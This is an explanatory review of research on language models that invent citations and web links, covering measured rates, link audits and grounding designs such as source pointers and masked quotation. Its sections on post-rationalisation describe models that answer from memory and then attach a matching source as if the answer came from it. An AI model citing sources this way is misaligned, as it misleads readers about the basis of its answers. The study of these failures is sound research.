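# Whether grounded and fact-indexed language models still invent citations and links, and what strict grounding costs

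## What grounding means and how a citation can fail

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Grounding means tying its output to documents or records outside the model, usually with citations that a reader can check. Search assistants, legal research products and tools for reviewing scientific literature all do this to some degree. Grounding is meant to stop models from inventing sources, which they sometimes do when asked for one. How well it works depends on the kind of grounding and on what one expects a citation to do.

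### Why a model writes references to nothing

The program works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a complete reference is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

P(reference) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

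The probability a language model gives a citation doesn't depend on whether the paper exists. Training makes text that people actually wrote more probable, so the model tends to cite a famous paper correctly, because its title follows its authors' names in thousands of documents. For an obscure paper, the same process produces a surname common in the field, a typical title, and a journal that publishes such work. Each part is plausible, but the combination may not match any record.

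In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) identify a citation that a language model probably invented, in a paper accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*, but no database lists that article. Xu and colleagues think a model generated the citation because the names and the journal are so generic.

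They also gave 13 models the same requests repeatedly and scored how often titles recurred (one minus the number of distinct titles divided by the number of citations). OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.51 for real references and 0.04 for invented ones, so it often repeated real references but rarely repeated invented ones. Across all the models, the share of invented references rose with the publication year given, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025, a year the training data barely covered.

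Models seem most likely to invent details about material they half know. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about obscure real papers and artworks, and about made-up ones. The models declined more readily when the item was made up. The researchers suspect that a made-up title leaves no trace in the training data, while an obscure real one leaves just enough to make a guess likely. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern within individual references in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. Even when a reference pointed to a real paper, the author list was right only 52% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model had typically kept the true first author and invented the co-authors.

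Web addresses also have a regular form, with a site's name followed by a few readable words. In *Octen-WebGR*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 real searches for a particular page and asked leading models to give the address from memory. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra put the right page first for 37.5% of these searches and named the right site for 52.4%. A wrong address in this test may still lead to a real page, but a model that names the right site and guesses the rest of the address can easily produce a link to a page that doesn't exist.

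Models do not invent citations unprompted. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, put questions to ten models without asking for sources, and none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that the prompt induces the fault, which seems to go too far, because the request triggers the invention but the model still produces it by predicting words. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* ties the problem to how the models operate, which fits the evidence better. Readers who want to check an answer have to ask for sources anyway.

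### How often it happens without retrieval

The most widely repeated figure comes from GhostCite, which found that between 14% and 95% of references were invented, depending on the model. That range combines runs with and without online search, though the offline runs alone give nearly the same spread. The models date from December 2024 to September 2025, and three newer studies provide more recent evidence. The latest, *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026), tested a single model at two settings for how much it reasons before answering.

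| Study | Models | Request | Share with no matching record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (GhostCite, offline runs) | 13 | 10, 20 or 30 references in a field of computer science | 14.7% to 95.3% |
| Naser | 10 | Recent or foundational work in four academic fields | 11.4% to 56.8% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 | The one reference missing from a biomedical passage | 10.2% to 98.4%; 35.3% for the five models released in 2026 |
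| Mobini and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 20 references relevant to a given paper | 12.4% at low effort, 6.8% at high |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers asked models to do. The GhostCite prompt required models to return an exact number of references and never an empty list, so a model that obeyed could not decline. Topaz and colleagues let models decline. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score in their study, inventing a reference in 10.2% of its responses, but it refused 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented a reference in 21.3% of responses.

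How freely a model can choose its references also matters. GPT-5.5 could name any 20 relevant papers, so it could keep to those it had learned in training. Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference to fit one specific place in a text. In 50 of their 69 passages, the reference they had removed was itself a published fabrication, so for some of those passages there may have been no real paper that fit.

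"No matching record" is also a slightly weaker claim than "does not exist". When Naser had a sample of 75 supposedly invented references checked by web search, 8 turned out to be real. Mobini and colleagues give the same caution about their unresolved cases.

When a strong 2026 model can choose which papers to cite, somewhere between one in fifteen and one in eight of its references cannot be traced. When a specific claim needs a specific source, the share is probably about a third. None of the four studies covers a model released after May 2026, and the rate may have fallen since. References that can be traced may still have incorrect details. The best performer in the biomedical test, Claude Opus 4.6, got the title, identifier, journal, year and authors all right in only 54.6% of its responses.

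### Memory, retrieval and fact stores

A model's parametric memory is what it has learned and stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The models in those tests could draw only on this memory. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents relevant to the question and places them in the model's input before it answers. A fact store is a searchable collection of short facts, such as a person's date of birth, from which the model takes values as it writes. Neither addition by itself erases parametric memory, so a model with ten retrieved pages in its input can write from those pages or from what it learned in training.

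A citation can therefore reach the reader by three routes, which look alike on the screen.

- The model types it from memory, with the results described above.
- The model copies it from its input, where the title and address stood beside the retrieved text. Copying is safer, but it still runs token by token. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, suspect that some systems blend the addresses of several retrieved pages into one that never existed.
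- Software attaches it. The model supplies only a short label or identifier, and a program looks up the full record.

In Octen-WebGR, software restricts the model to identifiers that a table converts into real web addresses, so the model cannot make up a link. It can still pick the wrong link, and its first choice is wrong for about 40% of the traffic.

Grounding can also be partial. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) built a tool that takes a paper's identifier and fetches the publisher's own record without using a model. When models revised their reference entries against those records, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. A model still wrote the final entry, so it could still introduce errors.

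### Four tests of a citation

A citation implies that the source exists, that the system retrieved it, that it supports the sentence it is attached to, and that it contributed to the answer. Any one of these can be false even when others are true.

Suppose someone asks a RAG system when the public library in the fictional town of Harrow Sound opened. The system fetches a page of town history that gives the year as 1911 and a council report on repairs to the building in 1962. The model answers "1911" and adds a citation.

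If the citation names a 1987 book called *Harrow Sound and Its Readers*, and nobody ever wrote such a book, the source is invented. (A link to a page that once existed and has since gone offline is a dead link, a different fault with a different remedy.)

Suppose the model cites the county gazetteer, a real book that the system never retrieved. A reader who checks the book may even find 1911 in it, which would support the answer. But the model produced the title from parametric memory, along with anything it writes about the book's contents.

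The citation may instead point to the council report. The report is real and the system retrieved it, but it covers the repairs and never mentions the opening. This is an unsupported citation, which is easy to miss without opening the source. Fan and colleagues give a real example in which a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual test questions, but wrote that the set covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper in fact stresses that the answers should not change over time.

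The last failure is the hardest to see. The model cites the town history, which does give 1911, but it would have written 1911 anyway and only afterwards found a page to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation and defines a faithful citation as one on which the answer causally depends. One test would be to change the date in the supplied copy to 1921 and ask again. If the answer is still 1911, it did not come from the page. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimate that roughly one in seven citations were unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions for the four related models they tested.

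If an answer is right and the cited page agrees with it, a reader checking one date has little reason to worry that the model didn't use the page to produce the answer. But a model that answers from memory and then looks for a matching page will do the same on other questions, including those where its memory is wrong or out of date. It will then cite a page that happens to contain the right words as support for the error.

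Anyone with a browser can check whether a source exists and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. But readers would need the system's logs to check whether the system retrieved the source, and an experiment like the one with the altered date to check whether the answer depended on it.

### Strict grounding and search

Under strict grounding, an answer may say only what the supplied documents or facts support, and the system must decline when they support nothing. Without the town history in the library example, a strictly grounded system should refuse to give a date, even if the model's weights encode the correct one, 1911. Fan and colleagues use a looser notion of grounding that also counts support from the model's own parameters.

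Turning on search does not impose this rule. The model can still ignore the search results, fill gaps in them from memory, or answer when they contain nothing relevant. Rao and Callison-Burch asked three models, with web search forced on, for the bibliographic entries of 931 papers. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. They argue that popularity should not have mattered if search had supplied the details, so the models must have relied heavily on parametric memory.

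That is probably right, but the gap overstates it. GPT-5's knowledge stops in October 2024, yet its accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those published in 2026. Memory cannot explain this drop, because both years come after the cutoff. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute it to search engines having indexed less of the newest work.

In GhostCite, turning on online search together with step-by-step reasoning left the share of invented references about the same for most of the 13 models, but GPT-5's share rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. Xu and colleagues set these options through a third-party service, so the result may be weak evidence about the search built into the vendors' own products.

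Fan and colleagues tested models with the vendors' own search and scored existence and support separately. On research questions, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Support improved proportionally less. With search on, the cited source still did not support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims (down from 73.8%) and 29.5% of Claude's (down from 83.9%). Part of the reason is that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they had found.

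## How often search assistants and research agents cite pages that do not exist

Web search makes invented links much rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Rao and colleagues checked the links of ten systems from 2024 and 2025 and classed between 3.0% and 13.3% of them as invented. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found between 0.1% and 1.8% for three models released from February to May 2026. Both studies probably count some real pages as invented, because a page that disappeared before any archive saved it looks the same as one that never existed.

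### Early tests

In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, tested eight AI search tools on news articles. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review that March.

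Of the 200 answers from xAI's Grok 3, 154 cited a link that led to an error page, and Grok 3 often made up an address even when it had identified the article correctly. More than half of the answers from Google's Gemini also had invented or broken links. The other six tools cited such links far less often, although Grok 2 tended to link to a newspaper's homepage rather than the article itself.

This task was harder than what most people ask of a search assistant. Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers (the programs that collect pages for a search index), so a tool might have had no permitted way to reach the article. The researchers expected it to say so when it could not. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles in its 200 answers, but it expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. The researchers ran each query only once and did not try to separate invented addresses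 from pages that had gone offline.

Error rates in ordinary use were much lower. *New Study* (Law, 2025), conducted for the search-marketing company Ahrefs, covered 16 million links cited by six assistants. ChatGPT had the highest error rate, with 2.38% of its links returning a "page not found" error. The baseline was 0.84%, which Search Engine Journal describes as the rate for Google's top search results. Because some search-engine links also fail, counting errors can't show which broken links a model made up.

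### How the audit separates dead links from invented ones

Rao and colleagues designed their audit to make that distinction, using two sets of questions. DRBench has 100 research questions in Chinese and English and comes with existing answers from 23 systems, ten of which they analysed. ExpertQA has 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields. They ran three models on these questions themselves and collected 168,021 links. They report 53,090 links for DRBench, but the counts for the ten systems add up to only 23,269, so the larger number seems to cover the whole dataset.

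When a program requests a web page, the server sends back a status code. Code 200 means the page is there, 404 means no such page exists, and 403 means the visitor is not allowed to see it.

1. A program requests the address. If the server returns the page, the link is live.
2. If the server refuses access with code 403, the link does not count as broken, because many publishers turn away automated visitors and show the same page to people.
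3. If the server returns any other error, or the connection fails or times out, the link is broken.
4. The program looks up each broken address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. If the archive holds a copy from any date, the page once existed and the link is dead. If it holds no copy, the link counts as invented.

An answer about the library in Harrow Sound might cite a council page on the library's history that the council has since deleted. The link counts as dead if the Wayback Machine saved a copy of the page, but as invented if it didn't, even though the page once existed.

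### Results by system

Eight of the ten DRBench systems are search assistants, which search the web and write a fairly short answer. The other two are research agents, which search and read over many steps before writing a long report. The last column shows the number of links per answer multiplied by the share of links that are invented.

| System | Links per answer | Broken | Invented | Invented links per answer |
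|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.4 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.4 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 0.6 |
| OpenAI research agent | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.1 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.0 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, search version | 4.0 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.3 |
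| GPT-4o, search version | 3.9 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 15.0 |

Google's research agent produced about 15 links per report that were classed as invented, and another six that were dead. GPT-4.1 produced about 18 invented links per 100 answers. The ranking of the search assistants is not very certain, since some of them supplied only 300 to 400 links. For GPT-4.1, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 7.7%.

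Rao and colleagues also pooled the systems by type and found that research agents invented 10.7% of their links, against 4.8% for search assistants. They suggest that errors may build up over many rounds of searching and writing. But Google's agent supplied 11,309 of the 15,430 research-agent links, so the pooled figure mostly describes that one product. Google's agent invented links at almost three times the rate of the same model with ordinary search, while OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than any of the four OpenAI search assistants. Because the audit covers only two agents and their results differ, it is weak evidence about research agents in general.

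The range of 3.0% to 13.3% also leaves out 13 of the DRBench systems. For three of these, every link was classed as invented, which Rao and colleagues took as a sign that no real web search had happened. Leaving them out was probably right, because the data did not show whether their links opened, but the worst systems may therefore be missing from the table.

For ExpertQA, Rao and colleagues report only broken links, without saying how many were invented. The rates were 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (GPT-5.1's figure assumes that all its 15,273 links to the discussion site Reddit work. Reddit limits automated checks, and the links that the researchers tried one by one did open.)

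These links came from the source lists that the vendors' search tools return, not from the text of the answers, so the models probably wrote none of them. But they broke about as often as the links from the eight search assistants on DRBench, whose broken-link rates ranged from 5.4% to 8.8%. Web search apparently produces several percent broken links under this test, so a rate in that range is little evidence that a model invented links.

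That also affects the comparison between academic fields, which uses the same ExpertQA links. Broken links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, with medicine at 10.8%. Rao and colleagues suggest that medical pages move or disappear as clinical guidelines change. This may be part of the reason, but in medicine 17.4% of Claude's links were broken, compared with 7.1% of GPT-5.1's and 5.3% of Gemini's. The sites a search tool returns seem to matter at least as much as the field.

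### Why some "invented" links were probably real

Rao and colleagues count a real page as invented if it has gone offline and the Wayback Machine never saved it. This makes it hard to justify their description of the invented-link rates as conservative lower bounds. They concede in a footnote that missing archive copies "over-count hallucinated ones", and in their limitations section they call the estimates approximate.

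Their main reason for calling the count a lower bound is that the audit leaves out links that returned code 403, some of which might be bad. To test this, they opened a sample of unclassified links in a full browser. Of the 383 that had returned 403, 99.7% led to a working page or to a site that was running but blocked access. So leaving such links out was reasonable, but hardly any invented links can have escaped the count that way.

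The same browser check suggests that the main audit overcounts broken and invented links in other cases. The audit counts a link as broken if the connection fails, and as invented if the archive also has no copy. Of 65 links that had failed to connect, about half led to a working site in the browser.

The audit can also undercount invented links by treating them as live, because some sites return a normal-looking page for any address. Nobody has measured how often this happens in the audit, and the true rates could be higher or lower than the published ones.

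Amani and colleagues provide a way to estimate the overcount. They collected chat histories from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with logs of the search results, so they could see whether a search had returned each cited link. Their test resembles the one above but counts a link as broken only if it returns code 404 or 410, which both mean that the page isn't there.

Of the 159,580 links that ChatGPT cited from its own search results, 2.00% were labelled invented, compared with 0.97% of the 8,930 links it cited from elsewhere. If the label were reliable, the share should have been higher among the links from elsewhere. Amani and colleagues conclude that invention occurs in both groups. It seems more likely that most of the search results labelled invented were real, because a search engine can hardly return a page that never existed. The pages probably disappeared between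 the chat and the check, without the archive having saved them.

The counts allow a rough correction. Among the links from ChatGPT's search results, 3,190 were gone with no archived copy and 2,566 were gone with one. If all of these pages once existed, the archive had missed 55% of them. Applied to the DRBench results, that share changes the picture a good deal:

- For OpenAI's research agent and the two Claude models, links classed as invented make up 35% to 38% of all broken links. Gaps in the archive could account for every one of them.
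- For Google's research agent, the gaps would explain roughly half of the 13.3%. That leaves about 7%, or eight invented links per report instead of 15.
- For the two Gemini search assistants, about 3.5% of links would still be invented.

This estimate is rough because the two studies counted different errors as broken links and the archive covers some sites much better than others. Still, it suggests that the low end of the published range may include very few invented links, and that invention accounts for at least some of the broken links at the high end.

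The correction doesn't change the results for the four OpenAI search assistants. Together they had about 109 broken links, and the archive had no copies of any of them. If these had been real pages that later disappeared, the archive should have had copies of some. Rao and colleagues infer that these models wrote addresses that did not come from their search results, but say they couldn't confirm this without access to the vendor's systems.

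The ChatGPT logs give that inference limited support. GPT-4.1 took 93.8% of its cited links from search results and GPT-4o mini took 88.8%, so models in these families did sometimes cite pages they hadn't retrieved. But links from outside the search results mostly worked, and many went to Wikipedia. The versions in DRBench may also have run with different search settings than in ChatGPT. A zero across four models from one company could also come from a quirk in how their links were recorded, which outsiders can't check either.

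### Models released in 2026

Amani and colleagues also sent 1,000 real user prompts to newer models that could search or answer without searching. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of the prompts and cited 534 links, one of which had no trace. Grok-4.3 searched on 766 and cited 4,406 links, six of which had no trace. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 825 and cited 6,790 links, 121 of which (1.8%) had no trace. However, every link Claude cited had appeared in its search results, so those 121 were probably real pages. These three models may invent almost no links on everyday questions.

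The change is largest for Grok. In early 2025, 77% of Grok 3's answers in the Tow Center test cited a link that led to an error page. Much of the difference must come from the task, since the Tow Center asked for one particular article and Amani and colleagues used whatever people had typed into ChatGPT. But the task is unlikely to explain all of it.

Reports written by research agents have improved as well. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models as research agents on 130 questions and tried to open every link. All of GPT-5.4's links opened, as did 97.2% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 94.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Links to paywalled or blocked pages counted as failures, so at most 5.9% of Gemini's links were invented, not counting any invented links that opened because the site returns a normal-looking page for every address. Two of the three open-weight models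 did much worse, with about 81% of links opening for Llama 4 Maverick and about 84% for OSS-120B. Onweller and colleagues built their own agent around each model, so the results don't carry over directly to vendors' own research products.

They also tested whether longer searches produce worse links by varying the number of steps GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could take, from 2 to 150. More than 92% of links opened at every setting, though a page that opens may not support the claim it is cited for. This suggests that longer searches alone don't make a research agent invent more links. The problem with Google's 2025 agent was probably how it turned retrieved pages into citations.

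Nobody appears to have published a link audit of search-connected models released in the second half of 2026. The Octen-WebGR test by Xu and colleagues included newer models, but those models answered from memory. The newest search-connected models probably cite nonexistent pages no more often than those of early 2026, since rates fell between the 2025 systems and the early 2026 ones. This is a guess from a trend across studies that used different questions and tests.

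### Checking links after the model has answered

Software can check a model's links before the reader sees them. Rao and colleagues released a small program, urlhealth, that requests an address and labels it live (code 200), dead (404 with an archived copy), likely invented (404 without an archived copy) or unknown (anything else).

Three models answered 435 of the ExpertQA questions using the link-checking tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could search and check links while writing an answer. Google's interface did not allow both at once, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer first and checked the links in a second pass. The models could replace bad links and check again. Claude typically took four rounds, while Gemini never took more than two.

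| Model | Broken in main audit | Broken before repair | Broken after repair | Dead or likely invented, by category | Unknown after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.4% | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.5% | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 19.7% |

The rates before repair differ from those in the main audit because the repair experiment used only a fifth of the questions and urlhealth counts only links that return 404 as broken. The main audit also counted most other errors. The narrower definition could explain why Claude's rate fell from 9.4% to 4.9%, but not why GPT-5.1's nearly doubled, since it should find fewer broken links. Either the smaller set of questions was harder for GPT-5.1 or the two counts cover different links, and Rao and colleagues don't say which.

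The results after repair are also slightly inconsistent. Rao and colleagues state that broken links fell below 1% for all three models, but their breakdown by category lists 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links as dead and 1.8% as likely invented, a total of 2.4%. Including links that a model proposed and then dropped could explain the higher figure, but it should also put Claude's total above its final rate, and Claude's total is lower. By either figure, the tool removed most of the broken links it could identify.

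The unclassified links are a bigger limitation. Between 10% and 20% of each model's links remained unknown after repair, mostly because of paywalls, blocks and timeouts. For the browser check, Rao and colleagues drew 600 unknown links from answers written without the tool, and 11% were dead. If the same share holds after repair, another 1.1% to 2.2% of each model's links don't work, which puts the total above 1% for all three models.

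The repair also depends on the model acting on the warnings. In a preliminary run with GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, 7.5% of the links in the final answers still failed. GPT-5 nano called the tool as instructed but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 48 invented links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. A program that deleted every flagged link would avoid this problem but leave some claims without a source. Rao and colleagues suggest going further and allowing a model to cite only pages it has visited.

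## Restricting a model to sources it was given

If a model can cite only sources the software has given it, nobody needs to check for invented links. In one design, the model writes a short label for a source, and software supplies the title and link. In another, the model can quote a supplied document, but software blocks every word that would depart from the text. If the software works, both designs prevent invented sources inside the citation itself. The model can still pick the wrong source, and the designs don't control what it writes around the citation.

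### Source pointers

A source pointer is a short label that the model writes in place of a link. For example, a search for the opening date of the Harrow Sound library might return the town history and the council report. Software numbers them 1 and 2, places both texts in the model's input, and keeps their titles and addresses in a table. The model writes that the library opened in 1911 and adds pointer 1. The software finds entry 1 in the table and prints the link. Because the model never writes the address, it can't misspell it or blend it with another one.

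OpenAI recommends this arrangement in a guide for developers. The model writes an ID such as turn0file1, and a separate program extracts the IDs and turns them into links. An ID can stand for a whole document, a passage or a range of lines. OpenAI suggests passages for most purposes, because whole documents give the reader a lot to search and exact line numbers are harder for models to get right. It also advises developers to stay close to the citation format used in training, since models make more mistakes with unfamiliar formats.

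The model still predicts the ID token by token, so with two sources in its input it could write a pointer to source 7. The sample prompts in the guide include the instruction "Never invent new block IDs", which would be unnecessary if the model couldn't do so. The instruction only makes the error less likely, but the program can catch it by looking up each ID in the table. If there is no entry 7, the program can delete the pointer or ask the model to try again. Without this check, nothing guarantees that the pointers refer to real sources.

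The conversion can also fail more obviously. In *Unexpected citation markers appearing in text output when using File Search*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that GPT-5's answers contained raw IDs where the links should have been. Such answers don't cite invented sources, but readers can't follow the citations.

Pointers don't protect against dead links, or against invented references in a supplied page. The model can repeat such a reference and attach a valid pointer to the page where it found it.

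### What Anthropic's citation feature guarantees

Anthropic sells a version of this design to developers. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the software splits each supplied document into sentences, and the model writes citations in a standard format along with its answer. The software then converts each citation into a document number, a position in that document and the text found there, so the quotation comes from the document and the model doesn't have to retype it.

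An earlier version of Anthropic's *Citations* said that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The newer version omits that sentence, although the mechanism appears to be the same. Anthropic's *Citations* (2024), a collection of worked examples, makes the equivalent statement that the feature will not return citations to documents or locations that the developer did not provide.

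Anthropic guarantees that the cited document was in the input and that the cited passage is in the document. It does not guarantee that the passage supports the claim, or that every claim has a citation. Anthropic warns developers who want to extract particular facts from a document that the software may not return a value or a citation for each one. If the prompt asks only for structured data, the response may contain few citations or none.

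One of Anthropic's examples mixes cited and uncited text. A customer of a fictional pet shop asks why an order has no tracking number. The model answers that the shop emails the number once the order ships, and correctly cites the help page. It then adds, without a citation, that the order probably hasn't shipped yet. This is a sensible inference from what the customer wrote, but a reader can't check it against the help page.

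Anthropic's *Search results* describes a related feature in which each citation carries the source and title that the developer provided. If the developer supplies a wrong title or link, the citation in the answer will be wrong too.

The guarantee has a larger gap, which isn't particular to Anthropic, because the design restricts only the pointer and not the prose around it. A model could write "According to *Harrow Sound and Its Readers*, the library opened in 1911" and attach a valid pointer to the town history. The citation would meet the guarantee, but the reader would still see the title of a book that doesn't exist. To rule this out, a developer would also have to check the prose for titles and references.

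### GopherCite and masked quotation

The design that blocks words goes back to GopherCite, a question-answering system from DeepMind described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). GopherCite is built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. It sends the user's question to Google Search and places text from the results in the model's input. The model then writes a claim, a document's title and a quotation from that document, with special marks around each part.

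Software follows these marks and keeps track of which of seven states the model is in:

1. At the start, the model can write anything.
2. Inside a claim, it can also write anything.
3. When the claim ends, it must begin a document title.
4. Inside the title, it must reproduce the title of a supplied document exactly.
5. When the title ends, it must begin a quotation.
6. Inside the quotation, each token must continue the current fragment, begin a new fragment from the supplied documents, or end the quotation.
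7. When the quotation ends, it can write anything again, including a new claim.

The software enforces these rules by masking. At each step it gives a probability of zero to every token that the rules don't allow in the current state, and the model chooses among the rest of its 32,000-token vocabulary. If the town history contains "the library opened in 1911" and the model has quoted as far as "opened in", it can continue with "1911" but not "1921". The same technique can restrict a model to values held in a fact store.

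Rule 6 lets the model join fragments. In one sample answer that the researchers wrote for the prompt, an ellipsis joins a heading to the second entry beneath it and skips the first. Joining fragments makes quotations shorter, but it puts words side by side that were apart in the source, and the mask doesn't check whether the combination is fair.

Even without the mask, around 75% of GopherCite's quotations were perfect after a short round of training on about 5,000 examples. In principle, the mask should rule out the remaining errors, but the researchers' version was an unfinished prototype, so they also had to penalise the model in later training for wrong titles and inexact quotations.

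GopherCite writes the claim before the evidence. Menick and colleagues express this as a product of two probabilities:

P(claim, evidence | question, documents) = P(claim | question, documents) × P(evidence | claim, question, documents)

No mask applies to the first factor, so the model can still post-rationalise by taking a claim from parametric memory and then supporting it with an exact quotation. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not try to ensure that the evidence is the reason for the claim.

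### What masking does to the probabilities

A small example shows what happens when software removes an invented source from the model's options. Suppose the input contains sources 1 and 2, and the model is about to write a pointer. It gives source 1 a probability of 0.5, source 2 a probability of 0.2, and source 7, which doesn't exist, a probability of 0.3. Masking sets the last figure to zero and divides the others by their sum:

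P′(source 1) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.71

P′(source 2) = 0.2 / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.29

The invented source is gone, and its probability has moved to the real ones. Source 1 is still two and a half times as likely as source 2, because masking adds no information about which of them is right. (Letting the model draw again until it names a real source would give the same result.)

The mask helps when one of the documents supports the sentence. If source 1 does, the chance of a correct citation rises from 50% to 71%. But suppose the sentence names the library's architect, whom neither document mentions. Out of 100 such sentences, the unmasked model would cite source 1 in 50, source 2 in 20 and source 7 in 30. All 100 citations would be wrong, but a simple lookup would catch the 30 to source 7, which doesn't exist. With the mask, those 30 would instead cite real documents that don't support them, so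 a lookup would catch none of the 100 and someone would have to read the documents to find the errors.

A designer can reduce this problem by also letting the model choose "no source". In GopherCite, once the model has marked something as a claim, it must give a title and a quotation, so it can't make that choice.

Masking a quotation carries another risk, because the software checks only one token at a time. Suppose the town history reads "Harrow Sound opened its public library in 1911" and the council report reads "The library needed a new roof in 1962". A model quoting the history might get the wording wrong and begin with "The library". The mask permits this because the council report contains those words. The model would normally continue with "opened", but the mask now allows only "needed". Unless the model breaks off the quotation, it will produce an exact quotation about the roof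 as evidence for the opening date.

Something similar may explain a poor result in the GopherCite study. Menick and colleagues gave the Gopher model a few examples, without further training, and masked its quotations. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, human raters found only 20.7% of its answers both plausible and supported. When software instead picked the best-matching passage after the model had written its answer, the figure was 42.1%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second method produced eight answers to each question and chose the one that best matched its source. Training and ranking later raised the figure to 66.9%, so the mask needs a model that already quotes well.

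### Why models miscopy text in front of them

A developer could instead ask the model to copy from its input. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They gave three small open-weight models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B) a long text and asked them to reproduce one part of it word for word. The models had to copy contract clauses, passages from scientific articles, blocks of Python code and synthetic login keys (long strings of random letters, digits and symbols). Apart from blank lines and similar formatting, a single wrong character counted as failure.

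The models made two typical mistakes. They changed text within the span, as when a model copying a key that contained "IPv" wrote "Ipv" and then carried on correctly, or they kept copying past the end of the requested text. Sometimes a model also stopped too early. In one case it copied only the first sentence of a laboratory procedure, treating the full stop as the end.

To see why, Zhang and colleagues measured a margin at each step. The margin is the model's score for the next token in the source minus its highest score for any other token, and the model copies the source token when the margin is positive. For most correctly copied tokens, the margin was large. Drift occurred where the right token scored slightly below another token. Overruns occurred where the span had ended but the next source token still scored slightly above the alternative.

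Giving source tokens a fixed bonus helps little, because it reduces drift but encourages overruns. Adding one point to every margin raised Qwen3-8B's average on the three realistic tasks only from 58.0% to 59.5%.

Their own fix, CopyGen, adds small trained components to the model without changing its weights. Once at least the last five tokens of the output match a sequence in the source, CopyGen can propose a longer stretch to copy. It then adjusts each token's margin in turn, up or down, depending on whether the model seems to be inside the span or at its edge. It keeps the tokens before the first one whose adjusted margin isn't positive.

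The table shows the average share of spans that the three models reproduced exactly. "Simple masking" restricts the model to words that continue the source, much as GopherCite does inside a quotation.

| Task | Plain copying | Simple masking | CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 13.7% | 0.0% | 23.6% |
| Scientific passages | 62.3% | 62.5% | 86.4% |
| Python code | 76.9% | 89.4% | 82.7% |
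| Random keys | 54.5% | 54.5% | 88.4% |
| Average | 51.9% | 51.6% | 70.3% |

Simple masking was the best method for code but brought no gain on average. Zhang and colleagues explain that it doesn't identify where the requested span should start and stop. It failed completely on contracts, where the models had to place the clauses inside a structured data format and the mask interfered with the formatting. Such a mask can guarantee that the words come from the source, but the model may still select the wrong ones for the user's request.

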